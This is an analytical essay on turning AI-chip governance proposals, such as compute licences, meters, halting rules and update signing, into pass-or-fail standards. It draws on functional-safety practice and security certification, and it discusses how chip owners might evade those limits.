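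Laboratories would also have to agree on what the terms in the requirements mean. Rekhi, Goren and Guo report in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop were still calling for unified vocabularies.

The March text of the Chip Security Act leaves a similar gap. As Rehman quotes it, the text requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Neither phrase sets a pass mark that a laboratory could use. The pass mark matters because even a low miss rate could leave many diverted chips undetected. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A check that missed 1% of them would have missed more than 4,500.

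Adding a numerical threshold cannot turn a ban on backdoors into a pass-or-fail requirement. A backdoor might respond only to one secret 128-bit value, and a laboratory that tried a billion values a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never find it. Banning only "intentional" backdoors adds another difficulty, because a deliberate flaw and an honest mistake can look identical in a circuit. Inspectors can examine the design and compare it with sample chips, but their findings are evidence of care, not proof that the device has no backdoor.

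A testable requirement can sometimes provide much of the protection that an untestable one would. A laboratory cannot confirm that a device will never spy on its owner, because it cannot examine firmware that nobody has written yet. But it can confirm that the device works behind a data diode, and an owner who installs the diode is protected against surveillance over that link, whatever the firmware does. Signals could still leak as radio waves or ultrasound, so Dalrymple wants the enclosure to generate masking noise, whose strength a laboratory can measure.

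### A limit on computation, written out in full

Proposals for compute limits leave out details needed for a pass/fail test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for "automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns" once a chip has used its licensed budget. To test this, a laboratory would need to know how accurately the chip must count the compute it uses, how quickly it must stop or slow down, and what must happen if someone cuts its power.

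Take a device that performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the H100 figure from Petrie and Aarne's encryption estimate, and give it a licence for 10²⁰ operations. At full speed the licence lasts about 14 hours:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 seconds

If the meter misses 1% of the operations, the owner gets about 8 extra minutes from each licence. If the meter is exact but the device takes 10 seconds to halt, the owner gets 2 × 10¹⁶ extra operations, or 0.02%. For a licence of this size, the meter's error therefore gives the owner 50 times as many extra operations as the delay. With a licence for 10¹⁷ operations, which lasts only 50 seconds, the same delay adds 20%. A standard should therefore express the meter's error as a percentage and the halting delay as a fixed amount.

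The definition of an operation can matter more than either. Processors often multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step. Counting that step as one operation instead of two doubles the computation the licence permits. The number format matters too. An H100 performs about half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so the same licence would last 28 hours with 16-bit numbers.

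With those choices made, the clause could read:

1. An operation is one addition or one multiplication, in any number format, by any arithmetic unit of the accelerator.
2. The meter shall record between 99% and 101% of the operations performed, for every workload in the reference set and at every voltage, temperature and clock speed in the stated range.
3. When the recorded count reaches the licensed number, the accelerator shall stop all arithmetic within 10 seconds by the laboratory's clock, and shall perform no more than 2 × 10¹⁶ further operations.
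4. The device shall meet these limits without any time signal from outside the secure enclosure.
5. After a loss of power, the device shall start with an allowance of zero and shall not accept a used licence again.

The upper limit of 101% protects the buyer, who would otherwise have no grounds to complain about a meter that overcounts. The halting rule limits both seconds and operations because an owner might slow the module's clock without slowing the accelerator. Any delay the module timed by its own clock would then last longer, but the cap on further operations would still apply.

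The word "stop" is also deliberate. If the standard let an unlicensed chip continue at 1% of full speed, as in the RAND scheme, the chip would perform another 10²⁰ operations every 58 days, as many as one licence allows.

Petrie's scheme avoids having to define an operation by counting clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. One sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. But cycles measure running time, not work done, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data uses up its licence as fast as a busy one. Counting cycles is good enough for disabling stolen chips, which was Petrie's aim, but it's a poor way to cap the size of a training run.

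A comparison between meters needs its own tolerance. Petrie proposes that a chip discard its remaining allowance when its readings disagree, since a warning alone would not deter anyone. If each meter may be wrong by 1% in either direction, two meters that are accurate enough to pass can differ by 2%, so a stricter threshold would punish owners who had done nothing wrong.

Under the rule on power loss, an owner whose power fails an hour into a licence loses the other 13 hours. This seems harsh, but to preserve the allowance the chip would need memory that the owner cannot rewrite or restore to an earlier state. Petrie's chip also records a licence as used before it raises the allowance. If it raised the allowance first, an owner could cut the power between the two steps and load the same licence again. A laboratory could test for this flaw by cutting the power at many points in the sequence.

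This record of used licences limits how short a licence can be. If each licence lasted 14 hours, a chip in constant use would need about 3,100 of them in five years. Petrie suggests recording them in one-time programmable fuses, which the owner cannot reset, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence took one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover the five years. The owner could then lose up to 18 days of allowance in a power cut, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait as long. New chips could include more fuses, so this is mainly a problem for chips already in use.

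A device could still pass the clause and undercount badly in use, because the owner can run programs other than the laboratory's reference workloads and might find an unusual instruction that the meter misses. The standard would also have to require a proof about the metering circuit, an attempt by skilled attackers to find a program that the meter undercounts, or preferably both.

### Ten thousand devices that all pass

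Suppose 10,000 devices each receive one licence under this clause. Together they can perform 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours. With ten licences each, they can reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than six days. Every device complies with the clause, but none contains any information about the total.

Small errors add up in the same way. A 1% undercount on all 10,000 devices allows 10²² extra operations, as many as 100 more licences would. Random errors would mostly cancel out across chips, but if the design fails to count some operations, every copy would miss them.

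A regulator could control the total by limiting how many licences it issues to each owner. The cap would then depend on the regulator's records and its knowledge of who owns which chips, and the laboratory's certificate would cover only part of the system.

Petrie and Aarne propose having the devices keep a shared count. Each interlock stores a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the highest operation count it has seen for each. When it sends data onward, it sends the list first. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list and keeps the higher count for each. The interlocks need the full list because a single running total would count some work twice. For example, suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the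 first accelerator added that to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange.

The shared count can be a pass-or-fail requirement if the standard says that the count attached to a result must never be lower than the number of operations that contributed to it. A laboratory could connect a few dozen devices, run exchanges whose true totals it knows, and compare the attached counts with those totals.

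A developer could also get around the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the partly trained model from the cluster, and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices should accept incoming data only if an auditor has approved it or it is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ in successive runs. The delay would also keep recent text out of legitimate training runs unless an auditor had approved it, which could be a considerable burden on developers.

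Even an exact count of the computation used in training doesn't measure how capable the resulting system is. Petrie and colleagues describe a developer who trains several networks separately, each under the limit, and then routes every question to the network best suited to it. The networks exchange so little data that the chips have no straightforward way to recognise them as one system. Petrie and colleagues expect the split to make the system less capable, and they think further training or merging outside the controlled chips is unlikely to improve it more than a tenfold increase in computation would. On that estimate, a regulator worried about models trained with 10²⁶ operations should set the limit near 10²⁵. The estimate is their judgement, and they report no experiment to support it.

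### Why "blocks dangerous workloads" is not yet a requirement

A rule against dangerous workloads states the purpose of a limit instead of the arithmetic. A laboratory can test such a rule only if it has examples that everyone agrees are dangerous and that the module can distinguish from harmless ones. Petrie and colleagues give a case where the module can't do this. A chip searching a computer system for security holes does the same computation whether its owner means to repair the holes or exploit them. They also doubt that anyone can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a chip to check it automatically while the chip's owner tries to cheat.

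A narrower requirement, such as detecting AI training, comes closer to a pass-or-fail test. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. A standard could publish a set of workloads and require 95% accuracy on them. But at that rate, a data centre running 10,000 similar jobs a day would have about 500 misclassified, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers on jobs that an owner has disguised.

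Publishing the test makes it easier to disguise a forbidden job. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner can keep modifying the job until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the test secret would hinder this, but rival states would not rely on a device whose rules they could not read. An honest developer who appeals against a false alarm may also have to reveal the work that the device was supposed to keep private.

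Nvidia once sold a graphics card with a limit of this kind. In February 2021, graphics cards were scarce because people were buying them to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations). Nvidia announced that month that the software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The limiter responded only to that algorithm and its close relatives, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

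A laboratory could easily have written a test for Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining: run the Ethereum algorithm and pass the card if the mining rate falls by half. The card would presumably have passed. But miners eventually defeated the limiter, and in May 2022 one company said it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that several other currencies had been minable at full speed all along. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later.

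Anyone writing a standard for AI chips should worry about the change in the algorithm at least as much as about the better-known attack. A rule written to detect today's training methods may be useless against next year's, even if nobody breaks the device. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because the chip doesn't have to recognise what it is running.

Petrie and Aarne favour another way to learn about the workload. The developer declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check that the declaration is true. A laboratory can test this check by submitting false declarations. If 1% of the declared results are false, a sample of 500 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. People or a separate rule must still determine whether a truthfully declared workload is dangerous.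 Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declaration language and checking system alone would take about 20 person-years to develop.

### Fixed and updatable rules

A laboratory can certify a fixed rule once. If the limit is part of the circuit, every later chip of the same design has the same limit, and no update can weaken it. The drawback is that the limit will become outdated, because it can't be amended the way a threshold in a law can. If the computation behind leading models keeps doubling every six months, it grows tenfold in 20 months and about a thousandfold in five years. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, which would offset only about 20 months of growth at that pace.

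Cryptography can also become insecure after a device is built. The blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* have built-in public keys, which the authoriser could not change if someone stole the private key or found a way to forge its signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer. This is one reason the paper mixes block designs, including some that use no cryptography.

If a device's rules can be updated, the laboratory certifies the update mechanism. In Petrie and Aarne's version, a device accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. This is easy to test. With five parties and a threshold of three, there are 32 possible combinations of signatures, and the device should accept 16 and refuse the rest. The laboratory would also try forged signatures, repeated signatures from one party, and out-of-date versions. It could finish these tests in an afternoon,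 but testing attacks on the hardware that checks the signatures would take much longer.

The resulting certificate would give little assurance about the limit itself, because the laboratory would have certified only the starting arrangement. Three parties could sign an update that removed the limit, and a conforming device would accept it. They could also change who may sign the next update. Dalrymple wants that freedom so that control can start with one or a few states and later pass to many.

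Frequent updates make the problem worse, because one every ten minutes would produce more than 52,000 versions a year, more than any laboratory could evaluate. Petrie and Aarne also point out that an owner can ignore an update until the current licence runs out. To enforce a new rule within ten minutes, the authority would need licences that last no more than ten minutes, and a short break in their delivery would then stop the whole site.

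To guard against abuse, Dalrymple proposes letting an update permanently rule out certain future policies. The April 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in a formal language and write a bottom layer of firmware that enforced those definitions and could never change. A simpler guarantee would be a minimum level of service that no authority could withdraw, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a high minimum would weaken the limit and a low one would be worth little to the owner. If someone later found a security hole in the permanent part, the authority could not repair it without the owner's cooperation.

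A standard can combine fixed and updatable rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a set range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Certification could make the same distinction. The meter, the halting circuit and the definition of an operation would stay fixed, while the size of a licence could vary between, say, 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. A laboratory could test both ends of the range and several points in between, then certify the device for the whole range. New firmware for the meter would need a fresh evaluation, regardless of who had approved it.

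This seems the best choice for a first standard because it lets regulators respond to events and still gives the laboratory something definite to certify. It would not provide everything Dalrymple wants. A regulator could tighten or loosen the allowance quickly, but a rule about a new training method would have to wait for a laboratory.

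## What can be borrowed from functional safety standards?

Engineers have written pass-or-fail requirements for protective devices for decades, and most now work from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general functional safety standard. *AI at work* (2021) describes it as the basic standard behind narrower ones for machinery and the process industries. A safety module for a robot arm could follow it almost unchanged. A module for an accelerator could use much of it, but some of its central ideas depend on conditions that don't hold for a limit on computation.

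### From a hazard to a failure rate

Work under IEC 61508 begins with a *hazard analysis*. A team lists the ways the equipment could hurt someone, then estimates how bad each injury would be and how often it would happen without protection. For each dangerous event, the team specifies a *safety function*, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. For the robot arm that loses power when someone steps into its work area, the safety function is cutting the power and the safe state is an arm at rest.

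The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more reliable it must be. IEC 61508 grades this reliability in four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level limits the function's dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more than once a year, and otherwise limits the probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Most frequent failure allowed | Probability of failure when needed |
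|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 years | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 114 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,140 years | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,400 years | 0.001% to 0.01% |

People may step into the arm's work area several times a day, so the hourly limits apply. If the team accepts one dangerous failure in 200 years, the rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the function needs SIL 2. Needless stops don't count towards this rate because they are not dangerous. The hourly limits would also apply to an accelerator whose licence runs out every 14 hours, while a cap that most owners never reach would fall under the last column.

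Engineers calculate these figures only for *random* failures, such as a relay wearing out, using data on how often each component fails. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) uses IEC 61508's definition of a *systematic* failure, which is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing or procedures can remove it. Every software bug is systematic, because the same input in the same state causes the same failure in every copy. IEC 61508 therefore controls software mainly through how people develop it, with stricter methods of specification, review and testing at each higher level.

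A device can also test itself for faults. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that automatic self-tests detect. If dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour and self-tests catch 90% of them, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detected failures can be discounted only if the device then reaches its safe state in time. A safety module could test its meter by having the accelerator run a calculation with a known operation count. Under the usual route through the standard, a complex part such as a processor, used without a backup, can reach SIL 3 only if at least 99% of its failures are harmless or detected.

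Finally, someone independent has to assess the work. At SIL 1 this can be a colleague who took no part in the design, but at SIL 4 it has to be a separate organisation. A limit agreed between rival states would need a separate organisation at any SIL, since the states would distrust the designer as well as the design.

### What a clean test record proves

A laboratory could try to measure a failure rate directly by running many devices and waiting. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is:

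e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

After T hours without a failure, the laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷, the upper limit of SIL 3, it needs 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. One device would take about 3,400 years, and 10,000 devices would take 125 days. A single failure would extend the 10,000-device test to 198 days. For SIL 4, 10,000 devices would have to run for almost three and a half years without a failure.

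AI chips can accumulate the required hours faster than most safety equipment. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators reaches 3 × 10⁷ hours in twelve and a half days. But the hours also have to be informative, and for software they often aren't, because 10,000 copies of the same firmware running the same reference workload come close to one test repeated 10,000 times. New firmware also restarts the count. With the three-monthly updates suggested for flexHEG, each version would be replaced before a 125-day test was over. For the hardware, 125 days without a failure provides little evidence about wear in the fifth year.

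Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, studied this problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target there is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which would take 34 years to demonstrate with 10,000 devices. They also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and repair bugs, but this still takes far too much testing at such low failure rates. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version failed once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only once in 100 million. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that their versions fail independently would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to fitting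 three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which protects against one dishonest supplier but doesn't justify multiplying the three failure rates together.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that an observer with no strong prior opinion, who has seen T hours without a failure, should put the chance of another t hours without one at T/(T + t). When t equals T, that chance is one half, so a regulator with no other evidence would finish the 125-day test with even odds that the same 10,000 devices would run for another 125 days without a failure. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims as strong as 10⁻⁹.

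Testing is much more useful for a cap that owners seldom reach, because the laboratory can trigger the device as often as needed. About 300 successful halts in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1%, and about 3,000 would show that it is below 0.1%. With licences for 10¹⁷ operations, each trial would take about a minute, so 3,000 would take about 50 hours. The result would hold for owners who use the chip much as the laboratory did.

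### A simple monitor around a complex component

Aircraft engineers can use software that nobody can test to these levels by leaving it uncertified and putting something much simpler in charge of it. Seto and colleagues named this the *Simplex architecture* in 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. An advanced controller, which could be a neural network, normally steers the machine. A basic controller runs beside it, and a decision module switches to the basic one when the advanced one is about to do something unsafe. In the classic version, engineers certify the decision module and the basic controller in advance, but not the advanced one, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a precedent. Its main controller is complex, but a second one, using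 the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that the 747 could handle.

ASTM International's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269, standardises this idea for drones under the name *run-time assurance*. The uncertified part is called the *complex function*. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes control to a *recovery function* when the monitor triggers it. The standard requires evidence that the four parts other than the complex function are reliable. In a safety module, the guarantee processor would be the monitor, the halting circuit would be the switch, and stopping or slowing the chip would be the recovery function.

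The switching condition takes the most care. F3269 distinguishes a *predefined bound*, which the system must never cross, from a *trigger threshold*, at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must leave time to read the sensors, decide and complete the recovery. An aircraft descending at 200 metres a second that pulls up at five times the force of gravity needs roughly 500 metres to level out, plus 200 metres for every second of delay. If the delays total one second, the trigger must be at least 700 metres above the ground.

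A licence for 10²⁰ operations needs a similar margin. Under the clause in the previous section, the meter may miss 1% of operations and the chip may perform 2 × 10¹⁶ more before it stops. To guarantee that the true total never passes 10²⁰, the module would have to begin halting at a recorded count of about 9.9 × 10¹⁹. An owner with a perfectly accurate meter would lose about nine minutes of a 14-hour licence. That loss seems acceptable in return for a hard limit. The standard should specify whether the licensed number is the count at which halting begins or the maximum the chip may perform.

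Engineers disagree about how much of the assurance must rest on the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two methods. One is to verify the backup thoroughly in advance. The other lets the backup be as unreliable as the main controller, provided that the system checks each of the backup's plans and always keeps the last safe one ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that the second method is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The second method matters when the backup has to fly an aircraft, but stopping an AI accelerator is so much simpler that a standard should require the backup to be verified in advance.

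Researchers also disagree about how much assurance the monitor needs. Nagarajan and colleagues want the parts that bound a complex function to meet the same assurance level the function itself would have needed. For cars, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for a function at ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, with a monitor verifiable only to ASIL B. The stricter rule is the right one for a safety module. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, lets designers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B, but the AI component would then have to reach ASIL B too, and the monitor was added because nobody could certify the AI.

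F3269's coverage rule may be its most useful one for AI chips. It requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour, and a recovery function that can deal with it, for every condition in which the complex function may operate. Designers must fill any gap in coverage or forbid operation there. Applied to an accelerator, the rule would bar the chip from executing any instruction that the meter doesn't count. A chip with the floating-point loophole, which lets an owner do the work in unmetered integer arithmetic, would then clearly fail to conform.

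The standard is also meant to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification without repeating most of the work. This is a great advantage for AI because developers release new models every few months and a laboratory could not evaluate each one.

The fielded system with the clearest record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which ASTM International includes as a worked example. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they had lost consciousness or become disoriented. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses GPS to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it rolls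 the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It waits longer than a human pilot would to avoid interfering with the mission, and the Air Force requires that it activate only when necessary.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same count. The Air Force laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The Navy is preparing to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

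This is strong evidence that a simple monitor can work in service, but twelve successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no misses, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 22% of emergencies. The record also does not test a monitor on an uncertified AI, because Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and the unpredictable component is the pilot.

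### Guidance written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) extends functional safety to AI. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control. A safety module belongs in the last group. The Institution of Engineering and Technology notes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI developers use methods very different from those in conventional safety standards. Keeping AI out of the safety function avoids having to reconcile the two sets of methods.

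TR 5469 also sorts AI systems by how closely they are involved in safety, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. At usage level A1, the AI makes automatic decisions inside the safety system. At level D, it plays no part in the safety function and is separated well enough that it can't affect it. The report suggests three structures for containing an AI component's errors:

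- a backup built without AI, which takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions
- a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe range of actions
- several AI components whose outputs another component compares or combines

Most safety modules would be supervisors. Flehmig and colleagues' design for refuelling ships with hydrogen is an example of separation at level D. An AI system forecasts how a leak will spread and advises the operators. A conventional controller shuts everything down once the hydrogen in the air reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4%, regardless of the AI's forecast. Because the AI only gives advice, this is an easier case than one in which the AI must itself be limited.

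TR 5469 is guidance, so a laboratory cannot certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements, and the scope of its first part includes conventional safety functions around systems that use AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Experts from the international committees on AI and functional safety are writing it jointly, according to the British standards body BSI. It will also discuss in general terms how security threats affect safety. Voting on the committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

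### Safe states and measurable hazards

The hydrogen controller can measure the hazard and reach a safe state by closing valves, but a compute limit has no measurable hazard or safe state in the same sense.

TR 5469 uses IEC 61508's definition of harm, which covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. Exceeding a compute limit by 10²⁰ operations is not harm under this definition. It might contribute to harm much later, if someone trains a model and someone else misuses it, but nobody can estimate how often. Without that estimate, a team cannot derive a safety integrity level for a compute limit the way it would for a robot arm.

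A standard could instead derive the maximum failure rate from the share of chips allowed to escape control. If no more than 1% should lose their limit through random faults over five years, the rate has to stay below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2. At the highest rate SIL 1 allows, more than a third of the chips would lose their limit in that time. At the highest rate SIL 3 allows, about 440 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would be uncontrolled after five years, which is too few to matter much for a large training run. A design error shared by every chip would matter far more, and the SIL figures do not measure that risk.

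The safe state is harder to agree on. Stopping the chips looks safe to a regulator, but a hospital that depends on an AI service running on them would see a sudden stop as a hazard, and a rival state might see it as an attack. If a chip is steering a vehicle, halting it mid-manoeuvre could cause the kind of accident that functional safety is meant to prevent, unless a simpler controller takes over.

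Run-time assurance doesn't settle what counts as a safe state for a compute limit. F3269 defines a safe state as one in which the "Larger System" is within acceptable limits, and Nagarajan and colleagues leave the applicant and the certification authority to agree on what that system is. A halted chip is safe if the larger system is the chip itself, but may not be if it is the hospital using the chip.

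Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a training run, since the developer can resume later from a saved copy and nobody depends on the run from minute to minute. Chips that serve the public would need advance warning or a reduced speed instead. But a module that only counts operations can't distinguish training from service, so a regulator would have to assign the safe state by site when it issued the licences. An owner could then register a training cluster as a public service to avoid an abrupt stop.

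Recovery also works differently. Once Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up, the danger is over. If a module halts a training run after the limit, the developer still has the model and can copy it to chips that have no module. A late stop is therefore a permanent failure, which is another reason to set the trigger before the limit.

### Owners who want the device to fail

Lockheed Martin could safely give F-16 pilots an override for Auto GCAS, which automatically steers the aircraft away from an imminent collision with the ground, because pilots want the system to work. A compute limit would be pointless if the hardware's owner could override it, because the owner may want to exceed the limit.

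Functional safety standards already address deliberate tampering to some extent. Factory workers often disable the switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard, because the stops slow them down. ISO 14119, the standard for such switches, requires designers to consider why people might defeat them and to make doing so harder, but it mainly covers simple methods, such as using tape, screws or spare keys. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes malicious action among the causes that a hazard analysis must consider, and recommends a separate security analysis where such action is foreseeable, but it doesn't provide failure rates for attacks.

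A table of failure rates would make little sense for security. A bug triggered by one random input in 10¹⁵ hardly affects the failure rate in normal use, but an owner who discovers that input can use it every time, on every chip. Diagnostic coverage also suffers, because a self-test detects a broken sensor wire by its out-of-range reading, while an attacker will supply a reading that looks normal. Security certifiers therefore grade how difficult an attack is, using a score called attack potential.

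Safety and security requirements can also conflict. Gray, Lois and colleagues (2026) say in *Diverse Redundant Communications*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, that IEEE standards "prohibit" cryptography in nuclear safety systems. The quotation marks are theirs, and suggest something short of an absolute ban. They object that leaving cryptography out makes plants easier to attack, because it is the most mature protection against cyber-attack. But encryption can also compromise safety, because it adds complexity and delay, and a wrong key could make a receiver reject a genuine order to shut down the reactor.

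The Sandia team is trying to satisfy both sides with a small device, developed with the reactor company Kairos Power, that encrypts messages in a predictable way. By April 2026, encryption and decryption worked on a development board with five network ports, but the team had not finished writing and running the test cases.

A module for an accelerator can't leave cryptography out, because every licence depends on a signature. The conflict is milder there, since a rejected licence makes the chip stop, as the regulator wants, and the buyer bears the loss if the rejection was a mistake. Modules on machines face the full conflict. If a robot arm receives a stop order with an invalid signature, a security engineer would want the arm to ignore it and a safety engineer would want the arm to obey. A standard could require signatures only on orders that start the arm or relax a limit, so any stop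 order would work. Anyone who got onto the network could then halt the arm, which would be a nuisance in a factory and dangerous in an operating theatre.

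## What can be borrowed from security certification, and where has it failed?

Security certifiers have tested products against hostile users for decades, and two of their systems matter most for a safety module. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. It sets the same requirements for every product. Common Criteria, an international framework, lets the people who need a type of product write its requirements, and evaluators then grade how hard the product is to break. A safety module could use FIPS 140-3 for its cryptography and enclosure, but only Common Criteria allows requirements for a meter and a limit.

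### FIPS 140-3 and its four levels

FIPS 140-3 takes nearly all its content from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic code for the Go programming language, calls FIPS 140-3 "basically an empty pointer". NIST replaces the ISO annexes, which cover details such as the approved algorithms, with separate documents because these are much easier to change. ISO/IEC published a new edition of 19790 in 2025, as the testing laboratory atsec announced, but FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition.

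The manufacturer first draws the module's boundary, a line around every component that the requirements cover, and lists each port through which data, commands or power cross it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, restates each requirement as a numbered assertion, followed by the evidence the manufacturer must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. For a rule requiring an accelerator to halt within ten seconds, the manufacturer might supply a circuit diagram showing that the halt signal reaches every arithmetic unit, and the tester would time the halt.

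The choice of boundary matters for AI chips. NIST certified Nvidia's H100 as a cryptographic module under FIPS 140-3 on 28 July 2026, nearly four years after Nvidia began shipping it. The certificate covers how the chip handles keys and encryption. It gives a regulator no assurance about the performance counters that a licence scheme would rely on, because FIPS 140-3 has no requirements for them.

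The four levels differ most in physical protection. Utimaco (2021), a maker of security hardware, describes the levels in the previous edition, FIPS 140-2. Level 1 requires only production-grade equipment, and level 2 adds locks or tamper evidence. At level 3, the module must detect and respond to someone opening its covers or doors. At level 4, the whole envelope must detect penetration from any direction, and the module must immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and the current edition adds protection against errors induced by an attacker.

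NIST's *Certificate #4553* covers IBM's 4769, a level 4 card that plugs into a server, and *Certificate #4558* covers its successor, the 4770. Both certificates mark "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. In the previous edition of the standard, that heading covered attacks that infer secrets from a device's power use or timing, so a product could reach level 4 without being tested against them. Level 4 also requires a product to erase its keys, but doesn't require the permanent disabling that Petrie and Aarne want for limits on future use.

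Level 4 products are rare. NIST had 771 active certificates on 4 December 2026, but its public list doesn't show their levels, so it can't be used to count the level 4 products. The certificates for both IBM cards lapsed on 21 September, along with the others issued under the previous edition. In late November, NIST was still reviewing two versions of the 4770 under the new edition. Private Machines, another manufacturer, received a certificate for its ENFORCER R2 on 9 November. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the earlier ENFORCER R1 as a level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets on any physical tampering.

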